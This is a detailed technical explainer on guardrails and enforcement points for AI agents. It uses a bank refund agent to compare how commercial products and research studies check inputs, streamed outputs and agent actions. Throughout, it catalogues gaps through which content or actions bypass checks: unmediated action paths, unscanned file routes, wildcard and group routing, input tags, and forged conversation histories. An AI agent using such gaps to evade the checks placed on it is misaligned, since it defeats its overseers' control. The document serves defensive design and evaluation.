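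Tool guardrails belong to the function tool, so they run whichever agent calls it. OpenAI therefore recommends putting validation next to the tool that creates the side effect. This seems right for the refund limit, because the limit matters due to what the tool does, and the bank may later add another agent that can call the tool. `GuardrailAgent`, the version of an agent supplied with OpenAI Guardrails, similarly runs prompt-injection detection before and after each tool call and leaves checks such as jailbreak detection at the agent's boundaries.

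### Blocking and parallel checks

With a blocking check, the model call waits for the verdict. A parallel check starts alongside the model call, and the software cancels or discards the model's work if the verdict is unfavourable. If the check takes $g$ seconds and the model takes $m$, the waiting times for an allowed request are:

$$T_{\text{blocking}} = g + m \qquad T_{\text{parallel}} = \max(g, m)$$

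If a check takes 0.4 seconds and a model call takes 2 seconds (invented figures), the answer arrives after 2.4 seconds with a blocking check and after 2 seconds with a parallel one. Pydantic says its parallel mode adds no latency when the check allows the request, which is true as long as the check finishes before the model.

Running a check in parallel with the model call saves time but can waste tokens. In the bank's sample of 1,000 messages, the check flagged 59. Running it in parallel would save 0.4 seconds on each of the other 941, but the bank could pay for up to 59 model calls whose output nobody reads. This is worthwhile if model calls are cheap and most customers are honest. Pydantic recommends running fast local checks, such as keyword lookups, in sequence because running them in parallel would save little time.

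NeMo's `parallel` setting instead runs several rails at the same time as one another, and by default the input rails still finish before the model starts. Running the input rails at the same time as the model requires a separate setting, `speculative_generation`, which works only on IORails and only for non-streaming requests. NVIDIA recommends parallel rails for independent checks that spend their time waiting for a network service. Checks that keep the processor busy may not benefit.

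A check that runs alongside the model can't rewrite the input, because the model already has the original text. If a customer types her full card number, masking it during the call won't remove it from the model's input, and blocking the call won't keep it from the model's provider, which has already received it. Masking therefore has to happen before the call.

Some products enforce this restriction more strictly than others. Pydantic's harness raises an error if a parallel input guard tries to replace the prompt. IORails switches off speculative generation when an input rail rewrites text, and logs a warning. LiteLLM's *Custom Guardrail* only advises developers to use `during_call` just for blocking, because edits "may not land before the request leaves". If a developer ignores that advice, masking might work in a test but fail in production, depending on whether the edit finishes before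 the request is sent.

Rewriting also causes problems when several checks run at once. If one rail masks a card number while another sends the message to an outside moderation service, the service may receive either the masked or the unmasked number. NVIDIA warns of this race and recommends sequential mode for rails that change the input. IORails enforces this and runs the rewriting rails first so that later checks receive the cleaned text.

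Side effects are the more serious danger. In the TypeScript edition of the Agents SDK, input guardrails run in parallel with the model by default, and OpenAI's *Guardrails* page says the model may already have "consumed tokens or run tools" when a guardrail triggers. Suppose a fraudster writes to the support agent and the input check needs 3 seconds to recognise the attempt. The model requests a refund after 1 second, and the tool pays it half a second later. When the check correctly flags the message, the SDK throws an error, but the refund has already been paid.

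A parallel check can still prevent tools from running before it finishes. Pydantic's harness lets the model generate its response during the check but holds back every tool until the verdict arrives. LiteLLM's `during_call` has much the same effect because the gateway withholds the model's response until the check completes, so the bank's harness doesn't receive the refund request before then. The exception would be a tool that the model's provider runs on its own servers during the call.

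For the refund agent, the bank could set `runInParallel: false`, which makes the model wait for the check, or keep the parallel check and add a tool guardrail to the refund tool. The tool guardrail is probably better where delay matters, but it has to detect the problem from the tool call alone, and a £12 refund to the wrong person can look ordinary.

### Holding back a streamed reply

When the agent streams its answer, a guardrail can hold the whole reply until it has been checked, hold and check it in smaller windows, release text before the check finishes, or leave the stream unchecked.

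| Policy | What the customer can read before a verdict on it | Where it applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold the full reply | Nothing | LiteLLM's built-in checks such as Bedrock, by default; some AISIX guardrails |
| Hold one window at a time | Nothing in the current window, though earlier windows are already on screen | Azure's default mode; Bedrock's synchronous mode; other AISIX guardrails; NeMo with `stream_first` off |
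| Release first, check meanwhile | Everything sent before the verdict | Azure's Asynchronous Filter; Bedrock's asynchronous mode; NeMo with `stream_first` on |
| No check before delivery | The whole reply | TrueFoundry; LiteLLM's custom `post_call` checks; AISIX in monitor mode |

Holding text back costs time, and the amount depends mainly on the size of the window. If a window contains $W$ tokens, the model produces $r$ tokens a second and each check takes $g$ seconds, then:

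$$\text{delay before the first text} = \frac{W}{r} + g$$

A model that writes 50 tokens a second takes 8 seconds to produce a 400-token reply. If each check takes 0.3 seconds, checking the reply in 50-token windows puts the first words on the screen after 1.3 seconds but requires eight checks, while holding the full reply for a single check delays them to 8.3 seconds. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* describes the same trade-off for its buffer setting, where smaller buffers allow quicker rejection but require more calls to the guardrail service. If each window in this example went to Model Armor as a separate request, 150 replies in a minute would use up a project's default quota.

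Small windows also give the check less context. An account number may start at the end of one window and finish in the next, so neither half matches a pattern. LiteLLM lets a custom check catch split matches by withholding a set number of trailing characters until more text arrives. NeMo's `context_size` setting carries some earlier text into the next check, but NeMo rejects any configuration that combines streaming with a rewriting output rail unless `context_size` is 0 and `stream_first` is off. A masking rail therefore has no overlap between windows and could miss a number split across two of them.

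No window size helps when a sentence becomes harmful only as it goes on, because the first half may pass the check and reach the customer before the second half arrives. This may partly explain Kong's warning that "unsafe content may appear briefly before termination", even though its Model Armor plugin buffers streamed responses.

Azure's default mode has the same limit. According to Microsoft, the service buffers content and returns it in chunks. It keeps sending chunks until it detects content that the filter forbids, and the last chunk gives `content_filter` as the reason for stopping. The customer keeps whatever arrived earlier unless the bank's interface removes it.

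Developers notice when filtering delays streamed text. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for a library used to build AI applications, describes Azure's streams as slow and arriving in large chunks. It says some users reported that changing the streaming mode to Asynchronous Filter helped. In *GPT4o Hangs after first chunk*, a 2024 forum thread, developers concluded that content filtering was probably causing a similar stall and found the same option. This mode makes the text flow smoothly by showing it before the filter has finished checking it, so a developer fixing a slow interface could weaken a guardrail without thinking of the change as a safety decision.

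Amazon gives developers the same choice for Bedrock. In synchronous mode, the default, the guardrail scans one or more chunks before sending them on. In asynchronous mode, it sends each chunk immediately, scans in the background and blocks later chunks once it finds a violation. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* attributes "better accuracy" to synchronous mode. That wording is a little misleading, since both modes apply the same policies and the documented difference is that asynchronous mode lets the customer read text before it is scanned. Asynchronous mode can't mask sensitive information because, as with a parallel input check, the original text has already gone out.

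NVIDIA's sample configuration for NeMo checks text in chunks of 200 tokens and turns `stream_first` on, so a developer who copies it gets faster output but may show users text before it has been checked. OpenAI's *Examples* is more explicit about this tradeoff, labelling one sample "Streaming (fast)" and the alternative, which validates the whole answer before showing it, "Blocking (slow)".

TrueFoundry skips output guardrails on streamed responses because they need the complete response. It recommends turning streaming off for any step whose output feeds a tool. In LiteLLM, the effect of `post_call` on a streamed reply depends on whether the check is custom or built-in. A custom check examines the reply only after delivery, to record the result, while a built-in one such as Bedrock's holds the stream until the reply passes. Developers can use a separate hook to filter chunks with custom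 code as they arrive, and two settings make the built-in checks release text immediately. LiteLLM's `stream_scope` setting can also restrict a check to requests without streaming.

AISIX holds back streamed text whenever an enforcing guardrail covers the output, either in full or in windows depending on the guardrail. The default buffer is 262,144 bytes, far more than a support reply needs, and AISIX treats a stream that exceeds it as an execution failure. In monitor mode, AISIX holds nothing back and runs the checks after the stream ends. A trial in monitor mode would therefore show the bank roughly how many replies a new guardrail would block, but not how slow the chat would feel once blocking was turned on.

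Pydantic's `StreamGuardrail` holds each part of the response, such as a block of text or a tool call, until that part is complete and then passes it to the check. A short remark before a tool call can therefore appear quickly, but a long final answer can't appear until the model has finished writing it. The guardrail protects only the framework's event stream, so a developer who reads the reply through the separate `run_stream()` method can still receive the start of a part before the check is complete. Replacing text in the event stream also leaves the original in the message history, so a masked account number would go back to the model on the next turn unless another guardrail removed it.

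Tool calls are easier to hold back than prose, because a harness can't act on half a call. IORails can send text to the customer as it arrives while collecting the fragments of a tool call, and it releases the call only after the stream ends and the call passes validation. If the model wrote that it was refunding £5,000 and then requested the payment, the customer might read that message, but a failed check would keep the request from reaching the refund tool.

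## Which of an agent's actions a check can reach

The harness can hold back the £5,000 refund because the payment has to go through a tool call. Some of an agent's actions take other routes. Suppose the bank extends its support agent and puts a gateway in front of its tool servers, the programs that run tools for the agent. In one conversation, the agent searches the help pages and pays a refund, both through the gateway. The harness also writes a case note to a file, starts a separate program that prepares a letter, and connects directly to an outside company that scores the conversation for fraud. The gateway could stop a bad refund, but it can't check the last three actions because they don't pass through it.

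### Coverage and complete mediation

The bank can calculate coverage for actions as well as for content:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{relevant actions that pass through an enforcement point}}{\text{all relevant actions}}$$

The bank's gateway covers two of the five actions, or 40%. If only payments count as relevant, it covers the one relevant action, or 100%. A coverage figure is therefore hard to interpret without the list of actions used to calculate it.

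Other definitions count different things. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) scores a design by the share of item types that have at least one route to enforcement, monitoring or auditing, so adding a log could raise the score even if nobody reads it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists seven points in an agent's loop where a system could intervene. It separates choosing a tool from filling in the arguments, because an agent may have permission to issue refunds, but not one as large as £5,000. A product could intervene at all seven points and still miss the bank's connection to the fraud company, which doesn't go through the tool-call loop.

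Computer security has an older and stricter standard. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) addressed the US Air Force's problem of how people with different security clearances could safely share one computer. It describes a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, always run, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) states the second requirement as the principle of complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority."

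The same requirements apply to the bank's £100 refund limit. According to *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which applies Anderson's criteria to defences for agents, the limit fails all of them if it is a line in the prompt. Text planted in a help page enters the model through the same input as the rule and can override it. If the limit is a rule in the gateway, it is tamper-proof as long as the agent can't edit the gateway's settings, and it is easy to test because it compares one number with 100. A guard model with billions of parameters would fail the third requirement however accurate it was, because nobody can test its behaviour completely.

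Complete mediation is the hardest requirement to meet. The gateway checks every refund that goes through it, but not the direct connection to the fraud company. *Ring-0 by Default* concludes that a check outside the model is non-bypassable "only for the path it covers".

Anderson's report adds that if a system suspends its checks for some program, that program becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same requirements. The bank would need to protect and test its fraud connector as carefully as the gateway. Anderson's example is a Honeywell operating system that suspended its memory checks while its own supervisor code ran. That code had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to verify. A general-purpose agent harness would probably fail these requirements for the same reason.

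Saltzer and Schroeder also conclude from the principle that a system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, and that designers should be sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering an earlier decision. If an employee approves refunds to an account and the bank freezes that account an hour later, the remembered approval is out of date. Saltzer and Schroeder offer their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, so the bank has reason to look closely at an action outside the gateway, but the action may be harmless.

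### Fifteen paths and eight placements

To measure how much of an agent's behaviour a control reaches, Toyoda and colleagues first listed 15 action paths, the routes by which a model's decision takes effect. They drew the paths from real harnesses and refined the list in discussion with two AI models, which each proposed candidates and reviewed the others'. The list may not be complete.

They then identified eight placements for a control:

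- no control at all;
- a gateway for tool servers reached over HTTP, the protocol of the web;
- the same gateway, with the network blocking other outgoing connections by default;
- that arrangement, with local tool servers also routed through the gateway;
- the harness's own permission system;
- harness permissions plus an HTTP gateway;
- a policy engine inside the harness's process;
- the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles programs' access to files and networks.

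An outcome was derived for each path and placement. An action counts as checked if its channel crosses an enforcement point, bypassed if it crosses none and nothing else blocks it, and prevented if something outside the policy, such as a network filter, blocks it. Some outcomes are conditional because they depend on how a particular deployment is set up.

The table shows four of the placements. "Full gateway" means a gateway that also handles local tool servers and restricts the network. If it did not handle local tool servers, its results would be the same, except that both kinds of local tool call would bypass it. The other two placements inside the harness have the same derived results as harness permissions.

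| Action path | HTTP gateway | Full gateway | Harness permissions | Kernel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool that works only in the harness's memory | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked | Bypassed |
| File or network operation by the harness's own process | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| Separate program started by a tool call | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked | Checked |
| Direct network connection | Bypassed | Prevented | Bypassed | Checked |
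| Request through a helper on the same machine | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| Tool call over HTTP | Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Tool call to a local server over input and output pipes | Bypassed | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Tool call over another local channel | Bypassed | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Tool that itself calls a tool server | Conditional | Conditional | Bypassed | Checked |
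| Delegation to another agent | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Checked |
| Job handed to a scheduler or similar service | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Conditional |
| Program that keeps running after its tool call ends | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| Effect produced from the model's text without a tool call | Bypassed | Conditional | Bypassed | Checked |
| Other request over a tool connection, such as reading a resource | Conditional | Conditional | Bypassed | Checked |
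| Request from a tool server back to the harness | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| **Paths checked unconditionally** | **1** | **3** | **5** | **13** |

Five paths bypass every placement below the kernel: operations by the harness's own process, requests through local helpers, scheduled jobs, programs that outlive their tool call, and requests from a tool server back to the harness. Combining those placements doesn't cover these paths, because none has an enforcement point on them.

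Arguably, seven paths have no policy check. Below the kernel, only the network filter might stop direct connections and effects that occur without a tool call, and it blocks them without evaluating the bank's policy. A default block would still stop the agent from sending data to an unknown address, but it would also cut off the fraud company until the bank made an exception or routed that traffic through the gateway.

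A check in the kernel covers the most paths but has the least information about each action. A gateway can read the body of a tool request, and harness permissions can use the tool's name, its arguments and the session context. A kernel check has access to file paths, network addresses and process history, but not the tool name or session. It also picks up activity from unrelated programs on the same machine. For the bank's refund, it could detect a connection to the payment server but not read the amount or the customer's conversation, so it couldn't apply the £100 limit. The HTTP gateway checks only one path, but it can apply the limit because refund requests take that path.

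Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, provide some evidence of how many rules a kernel control could enforce. They found 1,361 policies in the instruction files that 64 software projects give to coding agents. Their kernel control, also called ActPlane, can enforce the policies that concern events such as running a command or opening a file, which made up about 45% of the total. Another 38% required inspecting file contents, which ActPlane doesn't do, and 17% concerned the agent's reasoning or style. A bank would have a different mix of rules, and more of them would probably depend on content.

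Some cells in the derived table look doubtful. Harness permissions supposedly miss operations by the harness's own process, and Toyoda and colleagues give a coding agent's file-editing tools as an example of these operations. But *Ring-0 by Default* reports coding agents whose harnesses block some of these writes or request approval for them, so permissions can cover part of these operations in some products.

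The results for harness permissions plus a gateway are also puzzling. A gateway alone conditionally checks both tools that call other tool servers and other requests over a tool connection. Adding harness permissions changes both outcomes to "bypassed", although the permissions shouldn't reduce what the gateway can inspect. These cells are probably mistakes, which weakens the claim that adding a gateway to harness permissions provides more information but no extra coverage.

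### How guardscope tests a control

Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope to test these predictions. Its static stage analyses a control's source code before anything runs. It first determines whether the control can block actions or only observe them, which kinds of action the control can parse, what records it writes and where it can be placed. For each of the 15 paths, it then follows a checklist that lists what the control would have to intercept and which code counts as evidence. It labels each path checkable, not checkable, conditional or uncertain, and cites the relevant source files. This stage also produces the configuration for deploying the control in the second stage.

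The empirical stage runs 15 fixed actions on a working deployment. These actions exercise only four of the 15 paths: HTTP tool calls, local tool calls over pipes, operations by the harness's own process, and direct network connections. The test software replays the same actions through a real harness each time, without a language model, so differences between runs can't come from a model choosing a different tool.

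Before measuring anything, the test software issues an action that the policy must deny. It continues only after the control has refused the action and recorded the refusal. Otherwise, actions that passed through a gateway while it was still loading its rules would wrongly count as bypasses.

During the run, the control records its own decisions while a separate sensor, Tracee, records activity in the kernel using eBPF, a Linux feature for running small monitoring programs there. guardscope checks the control's records against Tracee's, which it takes as ground truth. For example, if the gateway logs that it denied a tool call that would have written a file, guardscope counts the denial only if Tracee recorded no such write. Otherwise, it reports that the denial didn't hold.

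Each tool call carries identifiers that help match the two sets of records. An action that bypasses every check leaves no decision record, so guardscope recognises it by its target, such as a file or network address reserved for that test action. Without the kernel sensor, guardscope labels its results as self-reported and unverified.

The sensor can't read the content of a request or identify which tool caused an operation without the control's records. It also observes only operations that pass through the kernel, so it can't confirm a claim about a tool that works entirely in the harness's memory.

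### What the runs found

The team ran every placement with a harness called Pi. The gateway placements used agent-os-kernel, part of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which isn't a kernel control despite its name. The team repeated the HTTP gateway test with a second harness, OpenClaw, and got identical counts, which suggests that the result for that placement wasn't specific to Pi.

Below the kernel, the measured outcomes matched the derivation for the four paths tested. The HTTP gateway recorded decisions only for HTTP tool calls. Adding the default network block prevented the two direct network actions, and routing local tool servers through the gateway let it check the remaining tool calls. Each of the three placements inside the harness checked all seven tool calls and missed the other eight actions, which wrote files, started programs, opened network connections or accessed credentials.

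ActPlane checked seven actions at the kernel. It allowed six and killed one program as it started. It missed eight others, including every tool call.

| Actions in the test | Checked by harness permissions plus gateway | Checked by ActPlane at the kernel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 tool calls | 7 | 0 |
| 8 other actions | 0 | 7 |
| **Coverage of all 15** | **47%** | **47%** |

The two controls have the same coverage score but check none of the same actions. Together they would probably reach 14 of the 15, which supports the team's recommendation to combine harness-level and kernel-level tools, although the team didn't test this combination. The one action both missed was a network message sent over UDP, a protocol that needs no established connection. ActPlane's documentation lists this gap.

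The kernel run only partly matches the outcomes that Toyoda and colleagues derived, although they say their runs confirmed those outcomes for the action types they tested, including at the kernel. Their table marks HTTP tool calls and local tool calls over pipes as checked at the kernel, but ActPlane checked neither. The run matches the table on operations by the harness's own process. It matches only partly on direct network connections, because ActPlane caught one of the two.

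They explain the difference by treating the kernel column as an upper bound, because what a real control checks depends on its hooks, the places in the kernel where it attaches its checks. This is reasonable, but a run that falls below an upper bound doesn't confirm the individual predictions. A run in which ActPlane checked nothing would also have fallen below it.

The table would be more consistent if it marked those tool calls as conditional. It already marks scheduled jobs at the kernel that way, because observing them depends on which hooks the control has. The same is probably true of most of the 13 paths, so 13 is better read as the maximum coverage than as what a buyer would get.

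Zheng and colleagues make a narrower promise, that ActPlane checks every event delivered to a configured hook, and the run is consistent with it. Toyoda and colleagues had to keep the test machine on one kernel version because the other two they tried wouldn't load ActPlane's programs.

### How far the results extend

The results for the other 11 paths come only from analysing the designs. This includes every conditional outcome and four of the five paths that bypass all placements below the kernel. The analysis of those four may well be right, since it follows from where each control sits, but no run has tested it.

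The classification of products is even less certain. The study assigns about 50 product configurations to placements, fewer than ten based on a run and the rest on documentation. For example, it lists LiteLLM as an HTTP gateway and, with local tool servers enabled, as a fuller one, but lists Microsoft Foundry only as an HTTP gateway.

NeMo Guardrails, LlamaFirewall and Presidio are all classified as policy engines inside the harness's process, the placement with five checked paths. This overstates Presidio's coverage unless a developer has connected it to all five, because it finds personal data only in text it receives. The study also states that a policy engine in this position has access to argument values but not tool names, yet it lists Progent there and describes Progent's rules as applying to tool names. The classification is more useful for showing where a product could sit than for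 predicting what a particular installation checks.

The study concludes that deployed systems mostly use the placements with narrower coverage. This may be true of the products it lists, but the list doesn't show how many companies use each one. The study also gives every path equal weight. If the bank's agent had only HTTP tools and couldn't start programs or open connections, several of the 15 paths would not exist for it, and an HTTP gateway could cover nearly everything it did. Removing an unnecessary tool may therefore raise coverage with less effort than adding a guardrail. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend something similar with their principle of least privilege, which means giving each program only the permissions its job requires.

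A checked action can still be a bad one. If a programmer at the bank typed £10,000 instead of £100 as the refund limit, the £5,000 refund would cross the enforcement point, pass the rule and count as checked. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* states, "Coverage is not proof of security." Toyoda and colleagues say they measured coverage, not whether controls make correct decisions. For the counted actions, they report only two denials, one by Pi's policy engine and one by ActPlane.

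### Text that passes through unread

A gateway can carry all of an application's traffic and still leave some of the content unchecked. AISIX's *Guardrail Behavior* documents several such gaps. For example, the gateway runs no guardrails on its Files routes, which applications use to upload and download files. If the bank's application uploaded a customer's letter this way, the letter would reach the model provider unscanned, even if AISIX would block the same words in a chat message.

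AISIX scans the requests that start batch and fine-tuning jobs, but not the uploaded files. This wouldn't be clear from the usage log, because AISIX leaves the guardrail fields empty for file requests and adds no warning that the check didn't run. The documentation recommends screening files before they reach the gateway.

When AISIX stopped scanning models' reasoning, some existing rules became weaker without anyone editing them. If a forbidden term appeared only in the reasoning, a rule that used to block the response would now let it through.

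Input checks cover reasoning that an application sends back with its next request. Suppose a model is helping a bank customer and mentions another customer's account number in its reasoning. The number could reach the bank's application unchecked. If the application sends that reasoning back with the first customer's next message, AISIX could block the message under its default settings, although she wrote nothing wrong.

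In AISIX, an administrator can put several models in a group behind one name and let the gateway choose between them. A guardrail attached to one of those models runs when an application calls that model directly, but not when the request comes through the group. If the bank tested its personal-data check on a single model and later moved the support agent to a group for reliability, the check would stop running unless someone also attached it to the group. Guardrails attached to the whole environment, the caller's key or the team still apply to requests sent through the group.

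A guardrail on the wildcard entry `openai/*` covers every model that entry serves. If an administrator later adds a separate entry for `openai/gpt-4o`, requests for that model use the new entry and bypass the wildcard's guardrail. A guardrail attached to a model also never inspects MCP tool calls, because the gateway doesn't associate those calls with a model. The bank could cover both the new entry and the tool calls by attaching the check to the whole environment.

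AISIX can pass on unchecked data even when it buffers a reply for checking. The gateway extracts text only from event types it recognizes. If a provider sends valid JSON of an unrecognized type, AISIX forwards it unscanned, because rejecting it would break responses that work today. In live sessions, AISIX checks text but relays binary data without examining its content.

Model Armor's text-only integrations leave a different gap. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* says that this integration can't screen prompts or responses containing uploads such as PDFs. If a customer attached a PDF statement to her complaint, its text could enter the conversation unscreened, including any instructions someone else had hidden in it. The document doesn't make clear whether Model Armor would still check her typed message, so the bank would need to test this.

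Google Cloud tells developers to send documents to the REST API instead, which leaves enforcement to the bank's own code. The integration also covers only the `generateContent` method, so the bank can't assume it protects calls made through other methods.

Some vendors publish a single list of the events their products can't detect. HOL's *Non-coverage contract* lists, for each coding harness its Guard product supports, the kinds of event Guard can't detect, such as prompts, background sessions or certain file operations. Each entry links to the source code it is based on. The list is the vendor's own account and doesn't show how often the missed events occur, but a buyer can check each entry against the harness and version in use.

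## How finely rules are applied

A guardrail that covers the traffic can still apply its rules coarsely or finely. "Granularity" can refer to any of four properties, and a product may be fine-grained in one and coarse in another.

| Property | Definition | Coarse and fine versions at the bank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading window | How much content a check reads for one verdict | The whole conversation, or the latest message |
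| Attachment | The traffic to which an administrator ties a rule | Every application, or the refund tool |
| Rule specificity | How narrowly a rule describes what it forbids | "Hate", or "no refund above £100" |
| Unit of action | The smallest part of the content that the framework can remove or change | The whole reply, or the digits of an account number |

The survey by Wang and colleagues uses a single dimension, "safety granularity", with three levels. Token-level checks examine individual words or pieces of words, sequence-level checks examine a whole prompt or response, and session-level checks consider the conversation's history. This dimension mostly describes the reading window and leaves out attachment and rule specificity. The token level also mixes how much text a check reads with how precisely it locates harmful content. Wang and colleagues count one version of SelfDefend, a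 jailbreak defence, as token-level because it looks for harmful segments in a query, but it presumably reads the whole query to find them.

The survey doesn't apply its levels consistently. Its text gives Llama Guard and ShieldGemma as examples of sequence-level guardrails, but its table classes both as session-level. In its comparison of false positives, "session-level" means the check reads the prompt together with the response, so a check with that label might never read the customer's earlier messages.

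### How much a check reads

AISIX's default setting, `all`, rechecks the whole conversation, so a new rule also applies to old messages. Suppose the customer types her full card number into the chat, the agent answers, and half an hour later the bank turns on a rule that blocks card numbers. If she then asks when the refund will arrive, the rule blocks her question and every later one until the client drops the old message. A card number in one of the agent's earlier replies would have the same effect.

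With `latest_turn`, her question passes because the check reads only her new message and any tool results from the current turn, not the system prompt or older messages. A masking rule can rewrite only what it reads, so her card number still goes to the model unmasked with every request. *Guardrail Behavior* therefore recommends `all` for masking personal data across a conversation. Each guardrail has its own setting, so the bank could mask with `all` and block with `latest_turn`.

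Even `latest_turn` doesn't prevent every repeated block. If the rule had been on from the start, AISIX would have blocked the card number before the model could reply. If the client then kept the blocked message and added a new one, both would be part of the current turn, and AISIX would block the request again.

Checking only the last message also relies on the caller to supply an honest history. Someone with direct access to the gateway could put forbidden text in an earlier message, invent a reply to it and end with "please continue". The check would miss the forbidden text, but the model would still receive it. This matters less if the bank's own server stores the conversation than if many developers hold API keys.

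*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025), a study of guardrails in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), found that a wider window can make a check less reliable. The researchers gave five guards 6,795 harmful questions from seven benchmarks. Three of the guards were versions of Llama Guard, and the other two were OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-oss models, prompted to act as guards. Each guard judged every question twice, once alone and once with five Wikipedia passages retrieved for it by keyword search. The passages were harmless, so the verdict should have stayed the same.

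The main measure was the flip rate:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{items whose verdict changes when the passages are added}}{\text{all items}}$$

The average was 10.9%, and rates ranged from 3% to 24%, with Llama Guard 4 the highest. On average, 72% of the changes were from "unsafe" to "safe", which was always an error because every question was harmful.

The team also tested the guards on 54,179 responses from eight language models. Adding the passages to the question changed 8.4% of the verdicts on average. The responses had no safety labels, so the team checked 150 of the changes by hand and found that 64% replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one.

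Tests on 1,569 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones help to explain the input results. Encyclopaedic text changed about 14% of the guards' verdicts, but only a third of those changes were errors. The text seems to push the guards towards "safe", which makes them more accurate on harmless questions and less accurate on harmful ones. One passage caused most of the effect, and even randomly chosen passages changed verdicts.

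Neither attempted fix worked well. Telling the guards to ignore retrieved documents lowered the input flip rate for three of the five, but for four of the five it raised the share of flips that were errors. More reasoning lowered the larger GPT-oss model's input flip rate by only about half a percentage point.

The study covers five guards, one collection of documents and two search methods. The bank's fee policy isn't much like a Wikipedia article, so its flip rate could be higher or lower. The study's documents contained no planted instructions, so the results don't support leaving retrieved text unchecked.

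She et al. show that moving a check can change its verdicts. A check that runs before the search reads only the customer's question. In a gateway, the same guard model may read the question together with the fee policy that the application has added. Checking the question and each document in separate calls would probably avoid the problem, but it would cost more, and She et al. didn't test it.

### Which traffic a rule applies to

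The bank might want a hate-speech rule on every application, card-number masking on customer chats, and the £100 limit only on the refund tool, so several rules can match one request. Bedrock Guardrails, AISIX and LiteLLM generally apply all matching rules, whereas Microsoft Foundry and DeltaLLM, another gateway, can let a narrower setting replace a broader one.

| Product and date of documentation | Where a rule can attach | When several match |
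| --- | --- | --- |
| Bedrock Guardrails, January 2026 | Organisation or part of it, account, single request | All run, and the most restrictive control wins |
| AISIX, November 2026 | Environment, team, API key, model, MCP server | All run, and any block stops the traffic |
| LiteLLM policies (beta), November 2026 | All requests, team, API key, tag, model | All apply, broadest first by default; fallback policies apply only if nothing else does |
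| DeltaLLM, June 2026 | All requests, organisation, team, API key | Each level adjusts or replaces the set above it |
| Microsoft Foundry, June 2026 | Model, agent | The agent's guardrail replaces the model's |

Adding rules together lets a central team set a minimum. Under the scheme described in AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), a department at the bank can tighten the organisation's rules but not loosen them, with one exception. Applications can use input tags to mark part of a prompt for checking, so a department could avoid the check by leaving text outside the tags. Setting `input_tags` to `ignore` prevents this, but the sample policy in AWS's tutorial uses `honor`, so an administrator who copies it leaves the gap open. The organisation-level feature was in preview when AWS wrote that tutorial and became generally available in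 April 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026).

In AISIX, a guardrail with no attachment checks nothing. Suppose the bank attaches its card-number rule only to the support agent's API key, then replaces that key. Deleting the old key also deletes the attachment. The dashboard still lists the rule as "Not attached", but AISIX no longer applies it to the agent's traffic. If several attachments apply the same guardrail to a request, AISIX runs it once, using the attachment with the highest priority. If priorities tie, it uses the more specific attachment.

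Exemptions are awkward when every matching policy applies. LiteLLM's *[Beta] Guardrail Policies* describes a company that masks personal data and checks for prompt injection on every request. Its internal testing team has a policy that inherits both rules and removes the masking. LiteLLM says the team then gets only the injection check. But it also says that every matching attachment contributes its policy. The company-wide policy still matches the team's requests, so the masking should still run.

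The example may be wrong, or LiteLLM may handle `remove` in an undocumented way. Marking the company-wide attachment as a default should give the intended result, because LiteLLM skips a default whenever another attachment applies. Administrators can use LiteLLM's policy test to see which guardrails a given team would get.

Replacement makes exemptions easy, including accidental ones. In DeltaLLM, setting one API key to `override` can discard the guardrails that the organisation chose. In Foundry, an agent inherits its model's guardrail until someone assigns it another, which Microsoft says "fully overrides" the model's. A developer who gave the support agent a guardrail just to catch planted instructions could lose the model's hate-speech check. Microsoft also offers policies that require minimum controls on model deployments across a subscription. The bank would need to test whether those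 minimums still apply to an agent with its own guardrail.

None of the attachments in the table is limited to a single tool. AISIX comes closest by attaching guardrails to an MCP server, but one server might offer both a balance lookup and refunds, and the same guardrail would then apply to both. To enforce the £100 limit, the bank could use a pre-tool guardrail such as TrueFoundry's, which can validate a call's parameters and check permissions.

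### How specific a rule can be

Foundry's content filters have four broad categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. A classifier grades text in each category as safe, low, medium or high, and the administrator chooses the severity at which the filter acts. Prompts and responses can have different thresholds.

Microsoft's severity thresholds are quick to set up, but the bank has to accept Microsoft's definitions. Microsoft gives "I hate you! You are so stupid." as an example of low-severity hate, so a reply like that could reach a customer if the threshold is set at Medium. The bank also can't use a threshold to set a refund limit or ban investment advice.

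The threshold names are also easy to misread. Low flags content of low, medium and high severity, while High flags only high-severity content, but Microsoft's pages from June 2026 label Low "least restrictive" and High "most restrictive". A November 2025 version correctly describes filtering all three levels as the strictest configuration. An administrator who followed the newer labels and chose High for safety would let through content that Microsoft grades as medium severity, such as bullying and graphic violence.

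Guardrails AI allows narrower rules when a model produces structured data, because a developer can attach a validator to one field. For example, if an agent writes a case record with `complaint` and `reply` fields, a toxic-language validator on `reply` alone would stop the agent from insulting the customer, while `complaint` could still quote her angry message accurately. Field-level validation is less useful for ordinary chat, which has no fields.

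A written policy can be as specific as its author likes. The bank could give a guard model the conversation and the rule "Do not discuss another person's account unless the customer has power of attorney." The difficulty is getting the model to apply the rule correctly.

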